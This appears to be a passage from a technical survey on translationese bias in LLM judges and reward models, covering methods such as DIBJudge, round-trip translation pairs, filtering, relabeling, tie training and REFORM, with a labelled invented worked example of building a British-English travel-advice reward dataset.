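| Aya | High | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| Aya | Medium | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.055 |
| Aya | Low | 0.272 | 0.266 | 0.164 |
| XL-Sum | High | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.022 |
| XL-Sum | Medium | 0.095 | 0.123 | 0.012 |
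| XL-Sum | Low | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.069 |

### DIBJudge

DIBJudge tries to hide the translation trace from the judge. A small encoder reads the input and produces two sets of numbers. The judge bases its verdict on the first set, which should hold what matters for quality. The second set exists only during training and serves as a place to collect the unwanted signals. Training minimizes

loss = L_task + β L_compress + γ L_bias + λ L_separate

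The first term is the ordinary loss for producing the right verdict. The second limits how much information the first set can carry. Each number in that set has a mean μ and a variance σ², and contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number with mean 0 and variance 1 adds no penalty, because it is pure noise and gives the judge no information about the input. One with mean 2 and variance 0.25 adds a penalty of 2.32, so the encoder will use it only if it improves the verdicts enough to outweigh that penalty.

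The third term trains the second set on two side tasks, one for each proposed cause. One task uses round-trip translations to capture resemblance to English, and the other predicts how probable a text is. The last term is the sum of the squared covariances between the two sets. It falls when the first set stops varying with the second, which should remove the trace from the judge.

On a combined test of translationese bias, severity was 0.247 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.168 with compression alone and 0.083 with DIBJudge. DIBJudge also had higher general accuracy than mR3 when both used the same training data and the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench and 87.5% on MM-Eval, compared with 88.6% and 85.3% for mR3.

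DIBJudge also reduced two biases that its training didn't target. The correlation between an answer's length and its rating fell from 0.553 to 0.314, and the severity of the judge's preference for its own answers fell from 0.314 to 0.219.

The method helped least in poorly resourced languages, where judges have the greatest need for it. On BELEBELE, it cut the severity that remained after ordinary fine-tuning by 84% in well-resourced languages but by only 17% in poorly resourced ones, from 0.117 to 0.097. The relative gains were also smallest for poorly resourced languages on Aya and XL-Sum. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless describe the improvement as strongest in those languages.

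It's also unclear why the method works. When the researchers kept the separation term but dropped both compression and the side tasks, severity was 0.053, not far from the full method's 0.031 in the same comparison. Without the side tasks, nothing trains the second set to collect translation traces, so separating the first set from it shouldn't remove them.

A simple linear classifier could tell human text from translated text with 82.4% accuracy by reading the internal states of an ordinary fine-tuned judge, which shows how easily a scorer can detect the trace of translation. The same kind of classifier managed only 50.3%, about chance, when it read DIBJudge's first set of numbers.

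But a judge that couldn't tell the two apart would split its votes evenly when both texts are equally correct, giving a severity of 0.5, not 0.083. The low figure makes more sense if DIBJudge mostly got better at noticing factual errors, or if its numbers still contain traces that a linear classifier can't find. A judge that has to reward natural writing also needs some ability to notice translationese.

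### Literal wording and the English source

The Swedish dataset tests a more basic preference, which is the probability a language model assigns to each version. Kunz and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per token for the machine translation and the human one, using 16 models with up to 12 billion parameters. They scored the Swedish text both alone and with a prompt that gave the English line and asked for a translation. The table shows how often five of the models gave the human version the higher probability.

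| Model | Against OPUS-MT, Swedish alone | Against OPUS-MT, with the English line | Against OPUS-MT, with five earlier lines too | Against GPT-5, Swedish alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8% | 40.5% | 42.7% | 40.3% |
| The same model after more training on Scandinavian text | 56.7% | 43.0% | 51.3% | 44.5% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 49.7% | 41.3% | 45.7% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M, instruction-tuned | 49.5% | 32.2% | 34.0% | 44.0% |
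| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 58.3% | 48.7% | 57.0% | 46.3% |

With the Swedish alone, nine of the 16 models leaned towards OPUS-MT and seven towards the human. With 600 pairs, the standard error is about two percentage points, so most of the nine were close to an even split. The models still did poorly, because the annotators had picked lines where OPUS-MT's fault was visible.

Adding the English line made every model favour OPUS-MT more. The effect was strongest for word-for-word translations. With the best model from each family, OPUS-MT won 37 to 45% of these when the model was given only the Swedish, and 54 to 71% when it was also given the English line and ten earlier ones.

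Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave unnatural translations a lower probability, while Zhang and colleagues treat high probability as a mark of translationese. These findings seem to conflict partly because the first team measured the probability of the translation by itself and the second measured its probability given the English sentence. A literal phrase can be unusual in Swedish and still be the most predictable translation of an English sentence.

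All 16 models gave GPT-5's translation the higher probability more often than the human one, even without the English. That isn't always a mistake, since the annotator judged GPT-5's translation as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in another 6%.

Extra training on Scandinavian text raised Llama's preference for the human versions by nine points when the input contained only Swedish. This is the study's most encouraging result because it suggests that native text can shift the preference. But it is a single comparison, and most of the gain disappeared when the input also included the English line.

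A judge model, though, can assign a sentence a low probability and still rate it as the better one. A model's lean towards literal wording also doesn't carry over directly into its implicit reward under DPO, which starts at zero for every text.

### Why scorers treat the same trace differently

Training a scorer with round-trip translations as the rejected responses teaches it to give translated text lower scores, yet multilingual judges reportedly give such text higher scores. Both can be true, because the effect of translation traces on a score depends on whether they appeared in the preferred or the rejected responses during training.

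| Training pairs | Where the trace is | Effect on the weight b |
|---|---|---|
| Native text over its round trip | Rejected only | Falls |
| Whole dataset translated evenly | Both sides equally | None |
| Whole dataset translated, with livelier chosen responses | Both, but stronger on the chosen side | Rises |
| A strong English model's translated answer over a weak local model's own | Chosen only | Rises |

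The case in the third row is likely to arise by accident. If people preferred the English answers with more idioms and slang, those answers become the most awkward in translation, so the most awkward text ends up on the chosen side. The case in the fourth row can arise when a developer trusts an English model's content more than a local model's. In both cases the scorer learns to reward translationese without anyone intending it.

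Samuel and colleagues built a scorer of the first kind to measure fluency, using a reward model based on NorMistral and trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. In some pairs, the preferred sentence was a corrected version of one from a language learner's essay, and the rejected sentence was the learner's original. In the others, the preferred sentence was native Norwegian, and the rejected one was the same sentence translated into English and back, with a randomly chosen OPUS model for each direction.

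This scorer agreed with the native speakers on 85.5% of the pairs where they had a clear preference, while a typical annotator agreed with the consensus on 83.2%. The scorer also ranked the three models in the right order, with 92.2% for the one trained on its own answers, 85.7% for the one trained on translations and 65.3% for Mistral Nemo.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because a scorer that ignored the text and always ranked the three models in that order would have matched at least 86% of the clear preferences, judging by the win rates. The result shows that the scorer can tell a fluent model from a disfluent one, but not that it can pick the more natural of two answers by the same model. The scorer may also have learned as much from the learners' corrected mistakes as from the round-trip translations.

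There is less evidence for the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that translated and synthetic training data make judges favor translations, but acknowledge they can't trace the bias to particular data. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the averages by less than 0.03 in either direction. The reward model that Dang and colleagues used usually scored translated answers lower, but a weaker model had written those answers.

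It is safest to assume that a scorer trained only on evenly translated pairs keeps whatever preference its base model had. In Swedish, that preference ranged from slightly favouring the machine version to modestly favouring the human one, and it shifted towards the machine version whenever the English was shown. A judge given an English reference answer along with two Swedish answers may be affected similarly.

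## Checking and repairing synthetic pairs

A scorer learns to reward or penalize translation traces depending on whether they appear in the chosen or the rejected responses of its training pairs. A developer can therefore change what the scorer learns by changing the pairs. The easiest step is to discard pairs that are plainly unsuitable.

### Filtering by similarity

A similarity filter, such as Guo and colleagues' BLEU range, removes near-copies and garbled translations, but it can miss a small change that reverses the meaning, as the Moon example showed. Losing a single "not" from a 100-word answer lowers BLEU by only about 0.03, and the translator's rewording of the rest can easily hide a drop that small.

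Ghassabi, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Backtranslation Augmented Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation*, added a filter based on COMET, which depends more on meaning. They took sentences and their expert translations from WMT14, a standard English-German collection. A small model, Gemma 3 1B, translated each expert translation back into the original language. The original sentence became the chosen response, and the model's version became the rejected one. The prompt contained the expert translation, so the rejected response was the model's real attempt at the task.

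Their method also includes a BLEU limit, but in the experiment they set it to let every pair through, so only the COMET limit removed any. They set that limit at 0.7233, where they found a bend in the distribution of COMET scores, and kept the pairs that scored below it.

This rule keeps the pairs that the round trip damaged most. That suits a translation model, because its training should correct mistranslations. A developer who wants to teach natural wording would need the opposite rule, since this one favors pairs like the museum answer with its wrong arrival time and drops translations that are accurate but stiff.

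After DPO, the model's COMET-QE score rose from 0.703 to 0.748. Most of the other metrics improved slightly, but BLEU fell from 0.157 to 0.150. Ghassabi and colleagues report no run without the filter, so its contribution is unknown. It's also unclear which direction they trained the model to translate. The pairs they describe would teach translation into English, but they tested translation into German.

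Ghassabi and colleagues contrast their result with an English-to-Basque study by Luu, Soroa and colleagues (2026), *Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages through Monolingual Data and LLM*. In that study, ordinary fine-tuning clearly improved the translations and DPO added only a marginal gain, which Ghassabi and colleagues attribute to the lack of pair filtering. That may be right, but the two studies used different languages and models. Luu and colleagues also ran DPO after fine-tuning had already helped, which may have left less to gain. Training the same model on the same pairs, with and without the filter, would be a controlled test.

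### Checking the meaning

A short program can catch some of the errors that similarity scores miss. It lists the numbers, names, codes and web addresses in both responses and flags any that differ. In the museum answer, it would flag the change from MAY10 to MAI10. It would miss the change from "half nine" to "half past eight" unless it could convert both phrases into times.

An LLM judge can compare the rest. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the judge sees only the question and the two responses, and rates from 0 to 1 how well the responses agree on the facts. This works for questions about a single fact, such as a date. The second is for questions about causes or motives, where two different answers can both be right. The judge also sees the source document and checks the rejected response against it.

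With round-trip pairs, the original response serves as the source, so the simpler comparison should usually be enough. The judge still has to be proficient in the language, and it may miss an error that depends on a regional phrase such as "half nine".

Developers handle a flagged pair according to the purpose of the dataset. A scorer learns little about natural English from a pair with a changed arrival time, but the pair is a valid example of a factual error. Keeping pairs that teach natural English separate from pairs that show factual errors lets the developer decide how much of each to use.

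### Relabeling with a judge

The pairs that remain after a meaning check are those in which the translation is as accurate as the original, and some of these translations are better written. To find them, a judge compares the two responses in both orders. The developer swaps the labels if the judge prefers the translation both times, and treats the pair as a tie if the verdicts disagree.

The two-weight scorer shows what this can achieve. As before, suppose that the translation is the worse response in 80% of pairs. If the judge mislabels 10% of pairs, regardless of which response is the translation, the best weights satisfy

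σ(a − b) = 0.9 when the original is better

σ(a + b) = 0.9 when the translation is better

so a = 2.20 and b = 0. The scorer ignores the trace, because it no longer adds anything to what quality already predicts.

A judge that is biased towards originals passes that bias on. If it is right in 95% of the pairs where the original is better but only 70% of those where the translation is better, the weights become a = 1.90 and b = −1.05.

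Real scorers also detect translation traces much more easily than quality. Even with perfect labels, the trace would predict the better answer in 80% of these pairs, and a scorer that can't detect the difference in quality will rely on the trace. Relabeling therefore works best when the developer also adds pairs in which the trace doesn't predict which answer is better.

### Putting the trace on both sides

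Robust reward modeling, introduced in 2024, gets such pairs from the existing dataset. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with questions such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" All the chosen answers are in bold type, so a reward model could learn to pick the bold answer regardless of the question.

For each prompt, the method borrows the chosen and rejected responses from two other, randomly selected prompts. It then adds 14 pairs:

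- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own responses beats a borrowed one. Even "Royal Air Maroc", the rejected answer for RAM, beats a bold "Central Processing Unit", because the method assumes that a rejected answer is still a better fit for its own prompt.
- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

In round-trip data, four of the six ties compare an original with a translation, and each of these four pulls b towards zero. If the scorer recognizes irrelevant answers so reliably that the eight other pairs have no further effect, combining the four ties with the original pair, including its 20% chance of a wrong label, gives a = 1.23 and b = −0.29.

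The table shows how each set of weights would score a stiff but correct answer and a fluent but wrong one, when the correct answer is one unit better.

| Training data | a | b | Probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip pairs only, training stopped at b = −4 | 0.50 | −4.00 | 3% |
| Relabeled by a judge that leans towards originals | 1.90 | −1.05 | 70% |
| Round-trip pairs plus borrowed responses | 1.23 | −0.29 | 72% |
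| Relabeled by a judge with no such leaning | 2.20 | 0.00 | 90% |

The figure for borrowed responses is probably too optimistic because the added ties all compare irrelevant answers. The two-weight scorer has to treat a trace the same way in every answer, but a large reward model could learn to ignore translationese in irrelevant answers and still penalize it in relevant ones. The method also leaves every wrong label in the original dataset.

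Liu and colleagues tested the method on about 700,000 pairs from public datasets, using a scorer built on Gemma 2 9B that reads both responses. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They also used each scorer to train chatbots with DPO, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5% with the robust scorer and 33.5% with the ordinary one. These gains are large for a method that needs no new text, but neither test isolates translation traces.

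A tie can also pair two relevant answers. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a good answer, change only its surface features, and train on the original and the altered copy as equals, with each equally likely to be labeled the winner. They point out that collecting more ordinary pairs doesn't help, because the new pairs contain the same misleading correlation.

If the alteration were a round-trip translation, the ties would contain the same kinds of text as the preference pairs and contradict their labels. That would suit a developer who wants the scorer to ignore translationese. A developer who wants to teach natural wording should alter only the side effects of translation, such as changed quotation marks or split sentences, in an otherwise native text. The scorer can then learn to ignore those features and still mark down stiff wording.

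Not every tie is worth training on. If m is the gap between the scores of the two versions, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is zero when the scorer already rates them equally. Moya and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about how the altered features vary, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2)

A tie with a gap of 4 should therefore help about 31 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. A developer can train a model on the original pairs, use it to score many candidate ties, and keep those with the largest gaps. Moya and colleagues report that ties selected this way reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger set of randomly chosen ties. A large gap can also mean that the alteration damaged the answer, so these ties need the most careful check that the meaning is unchanged.

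### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Yamamoto and Kawahara's style-debiased DPO uses pairs already in the dataset to cancel the effect of style. They had trained a model on new facts and wanted it to recall them more reliably. They used the reference answers as chosen responses and the model's own answers as rejected ones. In one experiment, a judge found that about two thirds of those rejected answers were factually correct, but ordinary DPO would still teach the model to avoid them.

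Style-debiased DPO leaves a pair unchanged if the rejected answer is wrong. If it is correct, the method swaps the labels and multiplies the loss by

w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. Suppose that two pairs out of five have one. Then w = 2/3, and the pull of style is 2 from the unchanged pairs and 3 × 2/3 = 2 in the opposite direction from the swapped pairs. The two cancel, and what remains is the factual difference.

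Yamamoto and Kawahara tested this on QuALITY, which has questions about long stories, and AToKE, which has questions about facts that change over time. For QuALITY, the table shows each method's best point during training.

| Training | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO, same learning rate as the style-debiased version | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| DPO without the pairs whose rejected answer is correct | 56.5% | – |
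| DPO with a correction for length | 57.3% | – |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

Removing the misleading pairs barely helped on QuALITY. The remaining pairs still have reference answers on one side and the model's answers on the other, so they contain the same difference in style. This is good evidence that filtering can't replace balancing.

The size of the QuALITY gain is less certain. Over three training runs, the best results averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The AToKE result comes from a single run.

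The proof of cancellation also covers only the start of training, when every pair has the same gradient weight. As the model learns the factual differences, the unchanged pairs lose weight and the swapped pairs can come to outweigh them, which would teach the model to prefer the rejected style. Yamamoto and Kawahara keep training short partly to stay close to the initial equal weights. By the end of their QuALITY run, 14% of answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, compared with 2.8% at the best point.

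For round-trip data, the method would swap the labels on every accurate translation. The pairs would then no longer teach the scorer to prefer natural wording, only to penalize the translator's factual errors. This could help a developer who has inherited a round-trip dataset and wants a scorer that rewards accuracy, but it wouldn't help a developer who made the pairs to improve style.

### Choosing the difference in advance

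Developers can also start from the quality they want to teach. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPS, a method that begins with a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A model writes prompts where the criterion might apply, and several models answer each one. An LLM judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion. In a separate request that doesn't mention the criterion, the same judge scores the answer's overall quality.

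CAPS then tests whether the criterion matters for each prompt. It divides the answers into those that meet the criterion and those that don't, and compares their overall scores:

d = (mean of the answers that meet it − mean of the others) / pooled standard deviation

The default settings keep prompts with d between 0.5 and 2. A lower value suggests that the criterion makes little difference to quality. A higher value suggests that the difference is trivial to spot, or that the scores vary too little for d to be reliable.

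Individual pairs go through another check. If Δ_A is the gap between the two criterion scores and Δ_B the gap between the overall scores, the attribution ratio is

AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B)

CAPS drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6. If the criterion is "sounds like a native speaker", an accurate but stiff translation might score 4 points lower on the criterion and 2 points lower overall, which gives a ratio of 1. The museum translation might score 4 points lower on the criterion but 8 points lower overall, because it also gets the time and code wrong. That gives a ratio of 0.5, so CAPS would drop that pair.

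The ratio can't detect a difference that has no effect on the judge's scores. If curly quotation marks in every translation are such a difference, the pairs pass, but the scorer can still use the marks as a shortcut. CAPS reduces this risk by taking answers from several models, so no single process writes all the rejected ones.

Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs from the same pool of answers by training Qwen3-8B with DPO on each selection. IFBench measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and PLawBench tests practical legal work.

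| Pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Chosen by overall score | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| Chosen by criterion score | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| Full method | 35.0 | 47.9 |

Random pairs made the model much worse at legal work. Two legal answers can be equally fluent but rely on different statutes, so a random label will often mark the answer that relies on the wrong law as preferred. The full method did best on both tests, but each result comes from one training run.

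Checking pairs this carefully is expensive. The medical version of the dataset took 5.38 million judge calls to produce 2,000 pairs, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900. That is $0.80 to $0.95 per pair, close to the $1 that Lambert gives as a typical minimum for a human preference label.

Wang and colleagues also criticize CLAIR, the method that makes small revisions to a model's answer, writing that its intended and actual differences overlap by only 43%. This appears to be a misreading. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), who developed CLAIR, report an overlap of 43.11% in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, but that figure is the share of distinct tokens that the chosen and rejected answers have in common. It doesn't measure whether the revision changed what they wanted it to change.

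A higher score on that measure is better, because CLAIR is meant to change as little as possible. Pairs of answers sampled from the same model overlapped by 39%, so CLAIR's advantage over them was small. The museum answer and its round-trip translation overlap by 48%, counting whole words, but still differ in two facts, so making few changes doesn't guarantee that they are the intended ones.

### Testing the finished scorer

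Held-out pairs from the same round-trip process can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works on them too. A better test uses a good and a bad answer to each question, both written by people, and makes a round-trip translation of each. The scorer then ranks all four combinations. If the good answer is one unit better, the two-weight scorer with a = 0.5 and b = −4 gives these results:

| Good answer | Bad answer | Score gap | Correct order? |
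|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.5 | Yes |
| Translated | Translated | 0.5 | Yes |
| Original | Translated | 4.5 | Yes |
| Translated | Original | −3.5 | No |

Only comparing a translated good answer with an untouched bad one shows whether the scorer penalizes traces of translation. reWordBench's round-trip test translates both answers, so the effect of the trace cancels out. Translating both is still useful as a control, because translation may damage the good answer's meaning. If accuracy falls when both answers are translated, such damage may explain it. If it falls further when only the good answer is translated, this suggests that the scorer penalizes the trace.

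Another measurement uses held-out ties. Moya and colleagues average the squared score gap between the two versions of each answer. The result is 0 if the alteration never changes the score and 16 if it always changes the score by 4. Because the gaps are squared, cases where the altered version scores higher also raise the average.

These tests require the developer to know which feature to look for. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, search for errors without naming a feature. Their method, REFORM, uses a language model trained to give good answers. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens and chooses the one that minimizes

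r(prompt, text so far + token) − α log π(token)

The reward term r steers the answer towards a low score, and the probability term keeps it fluent. The paper prints the formula with a plus sign, which would favor unlikely tokens, so implementations need the minus sign shown here. If the finished answer is good but scores below a known bad one, the search has found a scoring error. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a model trained on reversed preferences and searches for high rewards instead.

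Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, then added the errors to the training data with corrected labels and retrained the reward model. In a round-trip dataset, the lowest-loss pairs would include those that the scorer solves most easily from the trace, so they are a sensible place to look.

On two safety datasets, the new reward models were more robust on average to four kinds of altered answer, such as wordier answers and answers with misspelled harmful words. They did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so both drops are within one standard error.

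Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the search finds misjudged answers without explaining them, so someone has to read them and work out what they share. The search also chooses only tokens to which a fluent model gives a high probability, so it may never produce the odd phrases that a translator would. Ranking the four combinations is a better test for a known trace, while REFORM is more useful for finding shortcuts that nobody suspected.

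### A reward without synthetic negatives

Some developers avoid synthetic rejected responses altogether. The Norwegian team compared only answers from the same fluent model, and DIBJudge is designed to hide translation traces from the judge. Google's translation team had a language model mark unnatural text directly.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a naturalness rater, a prompted version of the model that the team was about to train further. The rater marks passages that don't sound as if a native speaker wrote them, unless the source text was unnatural too. During reinforcement learning, the penalty applies only to the marked passages, whereas a rejected label applies to the whole response, including any parts that were fine.

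The rater needs no preference pairs, so it can't learn a shortcut from them. But it depends on what the model has learned about natural writing, which may be little in languages where the model writes translationese. It also uses the source text, and Kunz and colleagues found that showing models the English line made them favor literal Swedish.

The team combined the rater with four other rewards and didn't report a run without it, so how much it helped is unknown. Professional translators gave the largest TranslateGemma model better scores than Gemma 3 for seven of the ten language pairs they checked. The two models were about equal from English and Czech into German. TranslateGemma was worse from Japanese into English, mainly because it mistranslated names.

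### A small dataset taken through the checks

Suppose a developer is building a reward model for travel advice in British English. The model should favor natural wording, but not over factual accuracy. The developer starts with 1,000 answers by British writers and makes a rejected version of each by translating it into German and back. The counts in this example are invented.

| Step | Outcome | Pairs left |
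|---|---|---|
| Keep BLEU scores between 0.15 and 0.9 | Drops 30 garbled pairs and 130 near-copies | 840 |
| Compare numbers, names and codes | Sets aside 60 pairs | 780 |
| Have a judge compare the meaning | Sets aside 90 pairs | 690 |
| Have a judge compare the wording in both orders | Prefers the original in 480 pairs and the translation in 70, with no consistent choice in 140 | 690 |

Before training, the developer reads 100 of the remaining 690 pairs and finds four with a changed fact. The true share is probably between 1% and 10%, so the earlier checks may have missed about 7 to 70 pairs. People can spot these changes reliably because they are comparing facts.

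The developer then swaps the labels on the 70 pairs and marks the 140 as ties. If each tie counts as half a win for either side, originals win 550 times and translations 140 times. Even a scorer that used only the trace would now settle at a penalty of ln(550/140), or about 1.37. On the unchecked pairs, the penalty would have kept growing throughout training.

An editor can also reuse 100 of the 150 pairs set aside for changed facts by correcting the translation and putting the translator's error into the original. For the museum question, "Be there by half past nine, before the tour groups arrive" becomes the chosen response, and "Get there by half eight, before the coach parties turn up" becomes the rejected one. With these pairs added, translations are the chosen response in 240 pairs, and the penalty for a scorer given only the trace falls to 0.83. To rank the new pairs correctly, the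 reward model has to give more weight to the arrival time than to the wording.

Finally, the developer tests the reward model on 200 new questions, each with a good and a bad answer written by a person, plus a round-trip translation of each answer.

| Good answer | Bad answer | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 176 of 200 |
| Translated | Translated | 172 of 200 |
| Original | Translated | 186 of 200 |
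| Translated | Original | 152 of 200 |

Translating both answers reduces the number of correct rankings by only four, so the translator did little damage to the meaning. Translating only the good answer reduces it by another 20. In those cases the reward model still ranks a more naturally worded answer above a better one, and the developer should add more chosen responses that are stiff but correct before using the model.
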